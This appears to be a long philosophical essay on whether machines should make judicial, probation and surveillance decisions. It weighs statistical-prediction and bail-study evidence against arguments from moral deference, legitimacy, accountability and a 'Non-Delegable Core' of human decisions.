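Suppose a machine is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and an officer in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases, only the machine in 18%, and only the officer in 8%. So when they disagree, the machine is right about 69% of the time. An officer who always follows the machine is right in 90% of cases. An officer who overrules it in half of their disagreements, with no skill at choosing which ones, is right in 72 + 9 + 4 = 85%.

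The calculation would change for someone who could pick the right half of the cases. Lange rejects completely replacing one's own reasons and proposes strong deference by default, with four exceptions: the case lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something that the system probably did not consider. An officer who knows that a bus strike began at noon should overrule a system that has seen only the timetable, because the 69% is an average over all disagreements and is a poor guide to this one.

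### The argument from inconsistency

Officials who see the same facts often reach different verdicts. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge for the US Federal Judicial Center, 50 federal judges received the same 20 case files and chose a sentence for each. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

Disagreement of this kind limits how often the judges can be right. If 30 of 50 judges would send a defendant to prison and 20 would not, and only one answer is right, a defendant assigned one of these judges at random has at most a 60% chance of the right verdict. This argument is powerful because it needs no independent measure of what people deserve.

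This argument sets an upper limit on how accurate the judges can be, but it doesn't establish any minimum accuracy for the machine, which could give every defendant the same wrong answer. It also assumes each case has one right answer, when two different sentences might both be defensible.

A more famous study provides weaker evidence. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges and found that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then recovered after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner used simulations to argue that the study had overestimated the effect.

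### Clinical and statistical prediction

The evidence that formulas can beat experts is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines information about a person in his or her head, with statistical prediction, in which the information is combined by a formula that a clerk could apply. He collected 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counted, of outcomes such as success in training, reoffending on parole and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

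William Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, so the formulas' advantage is less decisive than people sometimes suggest. But the experts' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. This counts against the view that meeting people is what gives human judgement its edge.

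Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But experts see such exceptions too often. An officer who overrules a risk score for every wearer with a good story will be right about some of them but may still do worse overall than the score would.

### The New York bail study

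Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied machine learning to judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. They used records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their model used each defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to estimate the risk that the defendant would miss a court date.

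Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up in court, so Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges who received cases more or less at random. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and let the model pick the riskiest to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They then compared the share of the remaining defendants who missed court with the share among those the stricter judge had released. The outcomes for the remaining defendants were on record because lenient judges had released all of them.

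The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those then failed to appear. The researchers also simulated the whole system, for which they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In this simulation, the model cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. A second model, trained only to predict what the judges would decide, also outperformed them. This suggests that much of what only the judges saw in the courtroom, such as a defendant's manner, made their decisions worse.

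Nobody in this study handed over any actual decisions. Winter still relies on it in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022) for confidence that the technical and ethical problems of AI in court can be solved, but warns of large-scale discrimination and a lack of transparency in the meantime.

### Predicting risk and deciding who ought to be detained

The bail model predicts missed court dates or, in other versions, rearrest. A judge has to decide who ought to be detained, which a probability does not settle. If a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, somebody must still decide whether 30% is enough to jail a person whom no court has convicted. Two defendants with the same score may also differ in ways that matter, for example if one is the only carer for a small child. Rearrest also depends partly on where the police patrol, and not only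 on who commits another crime.

One reply is that people had already made the value judgement. New York law at the time told judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear, so the model predicted the risk that the legislature had chosen. Kleinberg and colleagues also avoided choosing a threshold by keeping the jailing rate the same as the judges'. If the same number of people go to jail and fewer miss court, the result is better however one weighs liberty against attendance.

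This reply works only if those two things are all that matter. The model achieves its gains by swapping some of the people in jail for others, which could sacrifice something missing from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem omitted-payoff bias. They also checked rearrest and violent crime, found improvements there, and showed that the gains were compatible with a smaller racial disparity in jailing. Those checks make it much harder to argue that the judges were pursuing some better goal, but they cannot cover everything a judge might properly consider.

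A defender of handing over could instead train a model on the full question of who ought to be detained, but the only available record is of whom judges did detain. A model trained on those decisions might be more consistent than the judges, but when it disagreed with them, its designers would have no independent outcome to show that it was right. Meehl, Grove and Kleinberg could tell which predictions were more accurate because they could check them against outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a defendant appeared in court. Their evidence therefore strongly supports automating predictions that feed into a judgement, but only indirectly supports automating the judgement itself.

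### Volokh's test and a robot judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a way to assess an AI judge without any such outcome. He began with a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Evaluators compare a program's work with that of human professionals without knowing which is which, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average professional. For judges, Volokh measures how persuasive their opinions are. He argues that if a program regularly writes opinions that persuade a panel of experts as well as human judges' opinions do, we should accept it as a judge whatever goes on inside it, since we cannot see inside human judges either.

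Axios' *Can judging be automated?* puts the same question as a story in which everyone admires a court's opinion until they learn that an AI wrote it. Rabanos and Spaić describe a similar, real case in a legislature. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil adopted an ordinance before learning that ChatGPT had written it from a 49-word prompt. The councillor responsible said he had kept quiet because his colleagues would otherwise never have voted on it. On Volokh's approach, their ignorance was a strength because they had to assess the text on its merits. But the councillors enacted the ordinance themselves, whereas an AI judge's opinion would decide the case.

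Persuasiveness has a large advantage over the bail study's measures because it covers the whole judgement, including mercy and good sense as far as these show in the writing. But a persuasive opinion can be wrong. To test for this, the program could write an opinion for each side of the same case. If both persuaded the panel equally well, the program would have shown skill at advocacy rather than judging. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, grants that AI output now resembles a judge's in its presentation of the facts, the evidence and the law, but argues that AI and judicial decision-making are structurally incompatible.

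Zoe McCallum, who practises media and public law in London, made a blunter case in November 2026. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) is the edited text of her opening speech in a conference debate. It is written in the voice of the AI model Claude and does not necessarily state her own views. It argues that an AI judge would be more consistent, assess witnesses' credibility better, reason more transparently and work faster. In England and Wales, the Crown Court's backlog reached 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some people wait three to five years for a trial.

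The argument about speed is probably the best of these, because without a machine's verdict, somebody facing a four-year wait would have no verdict for most of that time. The argument about credibility is weaker, and McCallum concedes that machines still need to improve at judging it. According to the speech, AI reasoning has doubled every four months since 2019, but its footnote gives seven months for that period and four only for 2024–2026. The doubling was in the length of task that systems could complete with 50% reliability, which is too low for a criminal court. On bias, the speech points to an overwhelmingly white bench and to an AI trained on "every perspective we choose to give it". Somebody has to choose those perspectives, and that choice is itself an evaluative judgement.

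Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, replied that being judged by a machine still does not feel right, because people can sense countless differences between cases even if they cannot name them. That could be true, but Meehl's clinicians believed something similar about themselves. Where researchers could check the outcomes, relying on such unnamed differences mostly did not help.

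### Deferring on moral questions

The other main objection applies even if the machine's verdicts are excellent. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a moral advice app much like the one Adam consulted, and contrasts it with a map app, which few of us mind relying on. Many of us would think something was wrong with a person who used the moral app to decide whether to eat meat, even if it was always right.

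Sarah McGrath finds a puzzle in the contrast between deferring to others about ordinary facts and deferring to them about morality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the ordinary case of Luc, who believes that Tartu is in Estonia only because a friend who knows geography told him. Nobody finds this suspicious. Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), discusses Eleanor, who has realised that eating meat raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it. Her deference seems odd. Yet if there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and deferring to those people should be as ordinary as asking about Tartu. McGrath suggests that the oddness counts somewhat against the existence of moral facts. That would weaken the case for handing over judgement, which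 assumes that one moral verdict can be better than another.

Alison Hills thinks the problem is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills argued that we should aim at this understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out what follows in a similar case. Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she could not say whether eating eggs is wrong too. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills also considers whether deferring might damage one's character. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, both Hills and McGrath hold that someone who acts on deference alone does not act in a morally worthy way.

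This matters in practice for an official. If an officer sends the man with the tag a warning because a machine recommended it, the man may phone to ask what he should have done when he missed his bus. An officer who has only the machine's verdict cannot tell him.

The most direct reply is that the man has more at stake than the officer. Understanding is good for the person who has it, but a wrong verdict harms someone else. David Enoch has argued that when we risk wronging other people, we have strong reason to reduce that risk, even if this means deferring. An officer who insisted on working everything out herself, knowing that this would lead to more wrongful recalls, would be harming other people to cultivate her own character. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. Howell himself accepts that people who cannot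 get the answer in another way without a substantial burden should almost always defer. He thinks that deference reveals or causes a shortcoming in the person, which also answers McGrath's puzzle, because such a shortcoming is compatible with there being moral facts and experts who know them.

The kind of deference also matters. Howell finds deference least troubling when the other party knows more facts, somewhat troubling when they apply your own values for you, and most troubling when they supply values that you did not have. A machine that applies a probation service's published standards to an alert would fall in the middle category, and one that decided what the standards should be would fall in the most troubling. Howell also distinguishes acting on someone's verdict from believing it. If a machine replaced the officer, nobody in the service would need to form a moral belief based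 on the machine's verdict.

A machine that explained itself might remove much of the difficulty. On Howell's definition, an officer who reads the machine's reasons, sees their force and would now hold the same view without it has taken advice and is no longer deferring. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) would still object, on the grounds they give in *The Testimony Gap*, that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. A service could try to meet that condition by naming someone who does. However, reading and assessing the reasons takes time, which reduces the speed advantage that made the machine attractive. Lange also warns that people who defer without staying engaged may lose their own expertise.

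The harder problem is knowing whether the machine's moral verdicts are better. Checking its record seems to require already knowing the right answers, and then we would not need to defer to it. Howell replies that we can check a judge on questions we are competent to answer and then trust it on others, much as we accept scientists' expertise. This is reasonable for a person, whose good sense about easy cases usually extends some way into hard ones, but a service would need evidence that the same is true of a machine. A system that handled a thousand flat batteries impeccably might misjudge the case of a man who crossed the line to reach a friend having a panic attack.

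## The view that accuracy does not give a machine the right to judge

Some people would deny that a machine may decide what happens to the man wearing the tag, even if it judged panic attacks as well as it judges flat batteries. They think the right to judge someone comes from something other than being correct about them. They can still accept that the machine really makes judgements and that its judgements are good.

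### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what people typed and turning them into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes reach "correct" ones, but insisted that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

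Weizenbaum had two reasons for opposing judgement by computers. First, nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, so nobody should yet give it work that demanded wisdom. This objection would lapse if somebody built a wise machine. But he also thought that a computer would "always and necessarily" decide on a basis that no human being should accept. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), he explained that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might attain, but that it would learn about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. A computer might reach the same verdict on the tagged man as his officer does, but it would reach it differently because it has never waited for a bus.

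The reviews were hostile. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called his *An Unreasonable Book*. In a follow-up that April, *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy denied that different experience rules out understanding. He pointed out that people who can neither see nor hear can develop views of the world much like everyone else's. He also asked whether it would be immoral to try to write a program that gave psychiatric treatment if researchers tested its benefits and side effects like those of any other treatment.

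Weizenbaum had already replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that the harm it does matters. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. McCarthy answered that an operation which destroys essential parts of someone's personality is not a cure. If harm counts as part of the outcome, Weizenbaum's objection would not apply to a program that tests showed to be free of the harm he feared. Anyone who holds that accuracy is not enough even when the effects are good needs a different kind of argument.

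Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, was one of the book's harsher critics but accepted much of its conclusion. The *New York Times Book Review* accepted his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* but, as far as he knew, never printed it. In it he accused Weizenbaum of "out-and-out obscurantism" about the brain. Yet he agreed that compassion and judgement draw on a lifetime of being human, and he warned against "lazy delegation to machines" of moral decisions. Lederberg (1976) also wrote of a human responsibility for such decisions in the draft he had emailed to McCarthy in March.

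The most careful of the reviews came from Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reconstructed the argument roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to treat people as less than "whole persons", or to get something else to do so.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe every part of human experience.
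3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

Buchanan thought the idea of a whole person was much more complicated than Weizenbaum supposed. Sometimes we want to be anonymous, as when we vote. The tagged man might also prefer an officer who did not know that both his brothers were in prison. Taken to an extreme, the argument ranks the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program. Buchanan also objected to Weizenbaum's suggestion that some moral refusals need no explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that nobody can challenge a machine.

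Weizenbaum's complaint about responsibility holds up better than the argument about wisdom. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes him writing in 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, which leaves people with no basis for challenging it. A wiser machine would not solve this problem. Most of the later arguments develop some part of his complaint.

### Reasons from someone who can stand behind them

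The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for automated systems that largely determine what we may know, what we may have and what our options will be. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises his view that whoever designs or deploys such a system owes the public an explanation detailed enough for a reasonable person to work out whether the power over them is legitimate. Accuracy cannot replace this explanation, because someone who receives the right verdict without reasons cannot tell it from a lucky guess or an abuse of power.

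Suppose the man with the tag receives a letter saying that people with his pattern of movements usually go on to commit a serious breach. This may be true, but it gives him nothing to answer, because it is about other people. Now suppose the letter says that he was outside his zone for three minutes, that he blamed a missed bus, and that the service rejects this because the bus ran late and he could still have caught it. He can contest this letter, for example by replying that the driver did not stop, because it gives reasons about his own case.

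Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) carries the abstract of an article in which Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, argues that giving reasons is part of judicial power and not merely a safeguard on it. In his view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification specific to their case and can defend it. Statistical systems cannot supply one, he says, because their outputs are correlations. He would let software support a judge's decision but not replace it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of the cases he discusses, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score whose workings its developer kept secret, but required them to explain what else supported the sentence.

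The point about correlations is a strong objection to a risk score but a weaker one to a language model, which could easily have written the second letter. The letter might not describe what actually produced the verdict, but judges also rationalise, and an appeal court assesses a judge's written reasons without examining the judge's mind. If a machine's stated reasons were specific, open to review and accurate about how it decided, De Oliveira's only remaining requirement would be that a human being wrote them and can defend them.

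Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady want somebody to accept responsibility for a machine's output. Their reason comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as an act for which the speaker takes responsibility. On this view, the sentences of a machine that nobody can hold responsible are not yet assertions. Their condition is less demanding than De Oliveira's, since an officer could meet it by adopting reasons that she did not write. It also bases the objection on responsibility rather than on reasons as such, because a machine could give a good explanation and still lack the standing to answer for it.

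Abiri is more accommodating and does not think that anyone must be able to analyse every output in detail. As substitutes, he suggests published principles for the whole system, short letters in plain language where the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to get a decision reviewed. However, his subject is perceived legitimacy, and these measures might win people's acceptance without giving them everything Lazar thinks they are owed.

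### Taking part in the procedure

The political philosopher David Estlund raised the general problem when arguing against epistocracy, or rule by the people who know most: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepted that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denied that this entitles them to rule, because others could reasonably refuse to accept superior knowledge as a reason to obey.

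John Danaher applied this thought to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government in which algorithms make or structure the decisions. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. For a public decision procedure to be legitimate, good results are not enough. The people it affects must also be able to take part in it and understand it.
2. Heavy reliance on algorithms that people cannot follow reduces their ability to do either.
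3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the results improve.

Danaher distinguished two reasons people may not understand such a system. They may not know what data officials collect about them or how officials use it. Disclosure can fix this. Or the system may be too complicated for anyone to understand, even if its owners publish all the code. He considered several remedies for the second problem, including human review and technology that helps people keep up with the system, but doubted that they would be enough.

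If the rule is that a man wearing an electronic tag gets a warning for leaving his permitted zone on purpose, he knows to bring evidence to a hearing that he did not mean to leave. If a model instead combines 400 features of his movements, he cannot tell which fact would help him. Similarly, when officials consult the public, people can argue about whether a margin of error should be 25 metres or 50, but not about the value of a parameter in a neural network.

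Danaher's first premise is too strong if it requires everyone to understand the rules personally, since few existing institutions would pass. Hardly anyone can follow the tax code, for example, and few people have taken part in writing it. The premise is plausible if representatives can do the understanding, as when a lawyer follows the code on a client's behalf or legislators read an amendment and vote on it.

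The argument also does not apply to every machine, because it is an objection to power exercised in ways nobody can follow, whether by a machine or a person. A short formula that counts missed court dates is easier to follow than a judge's impression of a defendant's manner, so someone who accepts the argument would sometimes have to prefer the formula.

### Someone to answer for the verdict

If an official wrongly sends a person to prison, we expect that somebody can take the blame and that somebody can reconsider the decision. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) explains why the blame has to fall on people. A public body keeps its officials to their duties by rewarding and punishing them, which works because they care about their time, their jobs and their rank. A machine has no career to lose, so it cannot take an official's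 place in that system of rewards and punishments.

One could reply that penalties are meant to improve future decisions, and that engineers can retrain a faulty system more reliably than a manager can reform a stubborn officer. This is a good reply if improvement is the only purpose of blame. But a person who has spent three weeks in prison by mistake may want somebody to admit to having wronged him, and retraining does not give him that. People who agree about everything else in the case can still disagree about whether he is entitled to this admission or only wants it.

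*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government sent automated debt notices to people who had received benefits. Officials gradually removed human review of the notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case shows how much damage an error can do when nobody has to answer for it. It is weaker evidence about accurate systems, because Robodebt's calculations relied on the assumption that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year, which was false for many of them.

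Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because officials and AI systems work together. They deny that using machines inevitably creates such sinks. They attribute them to design decisions and consider an institution that creates one negligent. They ask institutions to keep lines of human accountability clear and fair, to ensure that staff can verify that a system is working, and to introduce AI only where it does not undermine a public body's legitimacy or long-term stability. On this account, the need for accountability limits how an institution may use a machine but does not rule out using one.

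A system can revise its verdict when given evidence that the bus never stopped, but asking whether the rule itself is too harsh is harder. Variety among officials is useful here. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials' differing moral outlooks correct and complement one another and allow some of them to question instructions or expose wrongdoing. The differences that make officials inconsistent also make it likely that one of them will object to a bad order. If a service replaces 200 officials with one system, that system may respond to the order in the same way every time.

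### The Non-Delegable Core

Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed in 2025 that some government decisions must stay with human authority however capable machines become. They call this class of decisions the Non-Delegable Core. In the fuller version that Engin and colleagues published in 2026, a decision belongs to the core if it does any of the following:

- determines somebody's fundamental rights
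- exercises coercive power
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgement in context, of a kind that nobody can fully specify in advance.

Engin and colleagues hold that for these decisions a person must be present "in the act of deciding", and that supervising from a distance or checking the output afterwards is not enough. They contrast this with Weizenbaum's view, because they take no position on whether a machine would decide badly. They argue instead that authority passes between people. A minister answers to parliament and parliament answers to voters, so anyone who traces a decision back through that chain must find a person who can bear responsibility for it. Adding a second AI system to check the first lengthens the chain without adding such a person.

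They also describe a paradox in which officials have less reason to second-guess a system as it improves, so the pressure to defer to it grows. They call deferring "delegation by another name". An official who approves whatever an excellent system recommends has therefore left the decision to the system.

Recalling the tagged man to prison clearly meets all the conditions, so an officer must make the decision. Recall takes away his liberty by force, he may lose a job that he cannot get back, and somebody has to decide whether his excuse is acceptable.

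A penalty for a late tax return is a much harder case. Britain's tax authority charges £100 if a return is even one day late, and a computer can issue the notice. The penalty is coercive because the state can take the money from someone who refuses to pay. On this view, coercion alone is enough to require an official, so one would apparently have to be present for every notice. It is difficult to see what the official would do, since the law has already fixed the deadline and the amount.

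Engin and colleagues could say that people made the decision when they wrote the law, but they reject that answer when it is raised as an objection to their own view. They argue that human authorship of the rules does not cover decisions in the core, because no rule could fully specify those decisions beforehand. This is true of the prison recall but not of the tax penalty. Their answer therefore depends on the condition about moral judgement, even though they list coercion as sufficient by itself.

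We could repair the view by making that condition necessary. A computer could then issue the penalty, and a person would decide whether a stay in hospital excused the delay. But a legislature could also write a completely specific rule that sent people to jail automatically after three zone breaches, and the repaired view would seem to let a machine apply it. Engin and Hand can hardly have wanted that. Perhaps, when so much is at stake, somebody must always be able to ask whether the rule-makers failed to foresee this case. The stakes would then matter because they determine how far we should trust a rule without asking that question. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out where the boundary lies in particular fields.

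Engin and colleagues add a second level for harms that no single decision reveals. Suppose a system closes minor alerts less readily for people in one part of the city. Closing an alert coerces nobody, and each wearer who receives a call may have no complaint about his own case, but the pattern could still be unjust over 100,000 alerts. For such harms they ask for continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct the pattern, rather than a person in every decision. Their main example is content moderation, where millions of small decisions can together narrow what the public can discuss.

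If a machine would make fewer wrongful recalls than officers do, keeping the decision with officers who ignore it sends more people back to prison by mistake. Letting officers consult the machine reduces these mistakes only as far as they follow it, and following it routinely counts as delegation. Engin and colleagues accept elsewhere that a government can also fail the public by declining to use a capable system. They do not say how many wrongful recalls are worth accepting to keep a human decision-maker, which anyone who puts the core of this view into practice will have to decide.

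### Borrowed authority

The main reply to these arguments is that accuracy does not give a machine the right to judge, but expertise does not give a government agency that right either. Agencies have authority because a legislature delegated it to them, with conditions, and a legislature could delegate some to a machine.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, develops the comparison using American administrative law, which controls government agencies. The paper is about governing AI itself, including questions such as where to set a risk threshold, so applying it to verdicts on people is an extension, but the problem has the same structure. Congress creates agencies that know more about their fields than Congress or the courts do, and that may drift from the purpose it gave them. Congress cannot check every decision on the merits, but it still manages to delegate.

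The law makes this possible by attaching terms:

- **Purpose.** Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must be especially explicit when it hands over a question of major importance.
- **Reasons.** The agency must consider the whole record and give its true reasons, not plausible ones that it thought of later. A court can check this even when it cannot tell whether the decision was correct.
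- **Participation.** The agency must give notice of new rules and consider the public's comments, and it must respect due process when it decides an individual's case.
- **Limits.** Some decisions may have to stay where they are. Caputo suggests that people might keep control of matters such as the military use of autonomous AI.

Applied to tagging, the reply would start with an act of Parliament that allows the probation service to issue warnings by machine for minor zone breaches and states what the warnings are for. The service would consult the public on the standards. Each warning would come with reasons that deal with the wearer's own account, a court could quash it, and Parliament could withdraw the power at any time. The machine's authority would then have the same origin as that of a probation officer, who is also unelected and may warn people only because the law allows it.

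The reply deals with most of the worry about participation, because people would have taken part through their representatives and the consultation, and the wearer would have a hearing. But the reply does not help if the system is so complicated that neither legislators nor lawyers can follow how it applies the standards. Danaher could fairly say that a consultation on such a system is only a formality.

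It also meets the demand for reasons, as far as their content goes. Caputo thinks AI might do better than agencies at this, because researchers can study a system's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, whereas nobody can inspect an official's mind. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the verdict, which nobody can yet guarantee. The further demand, that somebody be able to take responsibility for the reasons, is a demand for answerability.

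The comparison with officials only partly shows that someone would answer for a machine's decisions. British courts have accepted since 1943 that officials may take decisions in a minister's name without the minister ever seeing them. If a minister can answer for thousands of decisions by strangers, it is not obvious why she could not answer for a machine's. However, each of those decisions was also made by an official whom a superior can question and discipline, and a machine's decision has no such official behind it. Somebody still answers for the policy of using the system, but perhaps nobody answers for the particular verdict. That may be enough for a warning letter, but the comparison is no reason to think it is enough for prison.

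The Non-Delegable Core still holds, at least for cases like the recall, because no conditions on the loan would involve a person in the decision itself. Caputo does not really try to refute it. He says some areas might be best marked as non-delegable, and he thinks the final decision to accept a risk threshold might need to rest with an accountable human, even when a machine does the technical work of setting it. He and Engin's group disagree mainly about the size of the core. The tax penalty suggests it is smaller than Engin's list of conditions implies.

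An institution that gives a machine authority must also have that authority itself. Engin and colleagues point out that Scotland runs its own health service, while the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device law that governs AI used there. Approval from one does not automatically carry the other's authority. Private companies have a more basic problem. Abiri argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, can make those decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify a company having so much power over public speech. A platform that hands moderation to a machine therefore gives it no more authority than the platform already had.

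## The view that machines should detect and people should judge

Institutions can have a machine find events that may matter and leave a person to work out what happened and what to do about it, as the Ministry of Justice did in its tagging pilot. This is a middle option between letting the machine decide everything and keeping it out altogether.

People who doubt that machines can make moral judgements can accept this division, because machines would only detect and classify. People who think that accuracy gives no right to judge can also accept it, because an official still makes the decision. A separate argument for the division is that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes, so each can compensate for the other's. The philosopher Kevin Macnish developed this argument in detail for surveillance cameras.

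### Macnish on three ways to run a camera system

Macnish (2012), in *Unblinking Eyes*, compared three arrangements:

- **Manual:** an operator filters the images and decides what to do.
- **Partly automated:** a computer filters the images and an operator decides.
- **Fully automated:** a computer does both.

Filtering here means detection and classification, and deciding includes interpretation and evaluative judgement. A system counts as partly automated only if a person takes part in real time, so auditing the computer's decisions afterwards is not enough.

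Macnish treats the effectiveness of surveillance as a moral matter, much as a war with no chance of success is wrong under just war theory. Surveillance invades people's privacy, so a system that cannot achieve its purpose harms them for nothing.

Manual surveillance does badly by this standard, because operators have far too much to watch. In 2007 Glasgow had eight operators for 420 monitors, or about 50 each. In 2011 Worcester had one employee for up to 100 monitors. Even an operator looking at the right screen can miss an event while concentrating on another detail, or overlook a large change while the camera pans. Operators' attention also drifts because nothing happens for most of a shift.

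Operators therefore have to choose whom to watch, and they may choose by stereotype. Macnish relies on Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong, who observed 25 operators at three British sites for 592 hours in 1995 and 1996. Teenagers made up 39% of the people the operators singled out, but less than 15% of the population. Among people watched for no obvious reason, 65% were teenagers. Yet teenagers accounted for only 18% of the arrests that followed.

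These figures are suggestive but not conclusive. The streets may have had a higher proportion of teenagers than the country as a whole, and police often let teenagers off with a warning. Only 12 incidents ended in an arrest, so the 18% represents very few people. Macnish points out that the study was already 15 years old and that much of the operators' behaviour reflected their relationship with the local police. He used it because nobody had done a thorough survey since.

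Removing the operator can remove the operator's prejudice. A speed camera measures every car the same way, whatever the driver's race, age or manner. But Macnish argues that prejudice can also enter through the code. He imagines a city with 5,000 shoplifters, of whom 2,000 are teenagers. If its camera operators dislike teenagers and mostly film them, a programmer who uses the footage to describe how shoplifters behave will actually describe how teenagers behave. The resulting system might catch 40% of the shoplifters and miss the other 3,000, but it would look like a success because nobody has footage of the people it misses.

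Prejudice can also enter without any ill will. Macnish discusses software designed to detect whether a person walking away from a bag has left it with a companion. It infers who is together from how people move in a crowd, including how close they stay to one another. But people from different countries keep different distances and walk at different speeds (on average 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada). If the designers used only Western crowds, the software might not recognise a non-Western family as a group, and would raise an alarm when one of them walked away from their luggage. An operator's prejudice affects only the people on her own screens, whereas this error would occur wherever the software was used. However, the developers could correct it everywhere with one update, while a manager can't correct the prejudices of 25 operators all at once.

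Software in 2012 also lacked common sense. A program that flagged anyone bending down beside a parked car could not tell a thief from someone tying a shoelace.

### Why partial automation, and why more of it

Partial automation leaves the constant watching to the computer, which does not get bored, and gives the operator the harder work of figuring out what people intend. It can also limit the harm from false alarms, because a later stage can catch them. Macnish illustrates this with SPOT, a programme in which officers at American airports looked for signs of stress or deception. Between 2004 and 2008 they observed an estimated 2 billion people, chose 151,943 for a second screening, interviewed 14,104 and arrested 1,083, none of them for terrorism. Most of the people picked out by mistake therefore left the process before the interview, where Macnish thinks the serious harm begins.

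SPOT used human observers throughout, but the same reasoning applies to software. Designers can set a low threshold and accept many false alarms if an operator will dismiss most of them before anyone approaches the person on the screen. In a fully automated system, the computer would act on every false alarm.

Macnish then asks how much the operator should see. An "unblinkered" operator can look at any screen, while the computer draws attention to some. A "blinkered" operator sees only the screens the computer has flagged, which is the more automated arrangement. Macnish prefers the blinkered arrangement wherever it does not make the system less effective, mainly because it protects privacy. He imagines an operator, John, who sees his former girlfriend on screen going into a shop that sells lingerie. If John had been standing in the street, she could have noticed him and come back another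 day. If he were blinkered, he would see her only if the computer had flagged something suspicious.

Cameras distance the watcher from the watched, with mixed effects. An operator in a control room is in no danger and has time to think or ask for advice. But he cannot hear what people are saying, and he may never meet anyone who would change his mind about the groups he distrusts. Automation increases this distance. A person the computer has not flagged cannot appeal to an operator who is shown only what it flags, just as a homeless person without a travel card cannot plead with an automatic ticket barrier. Removing the operator's discretion prevents him from making exceptions out of sympathy as well as out of prejudice.

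Macnish reasons that if these effects of distance cancel out, privacy tips the balance towards more automation. He has no way to measure whether they cancel out, and someone who has needed a sympathetic exception might well think they don't.

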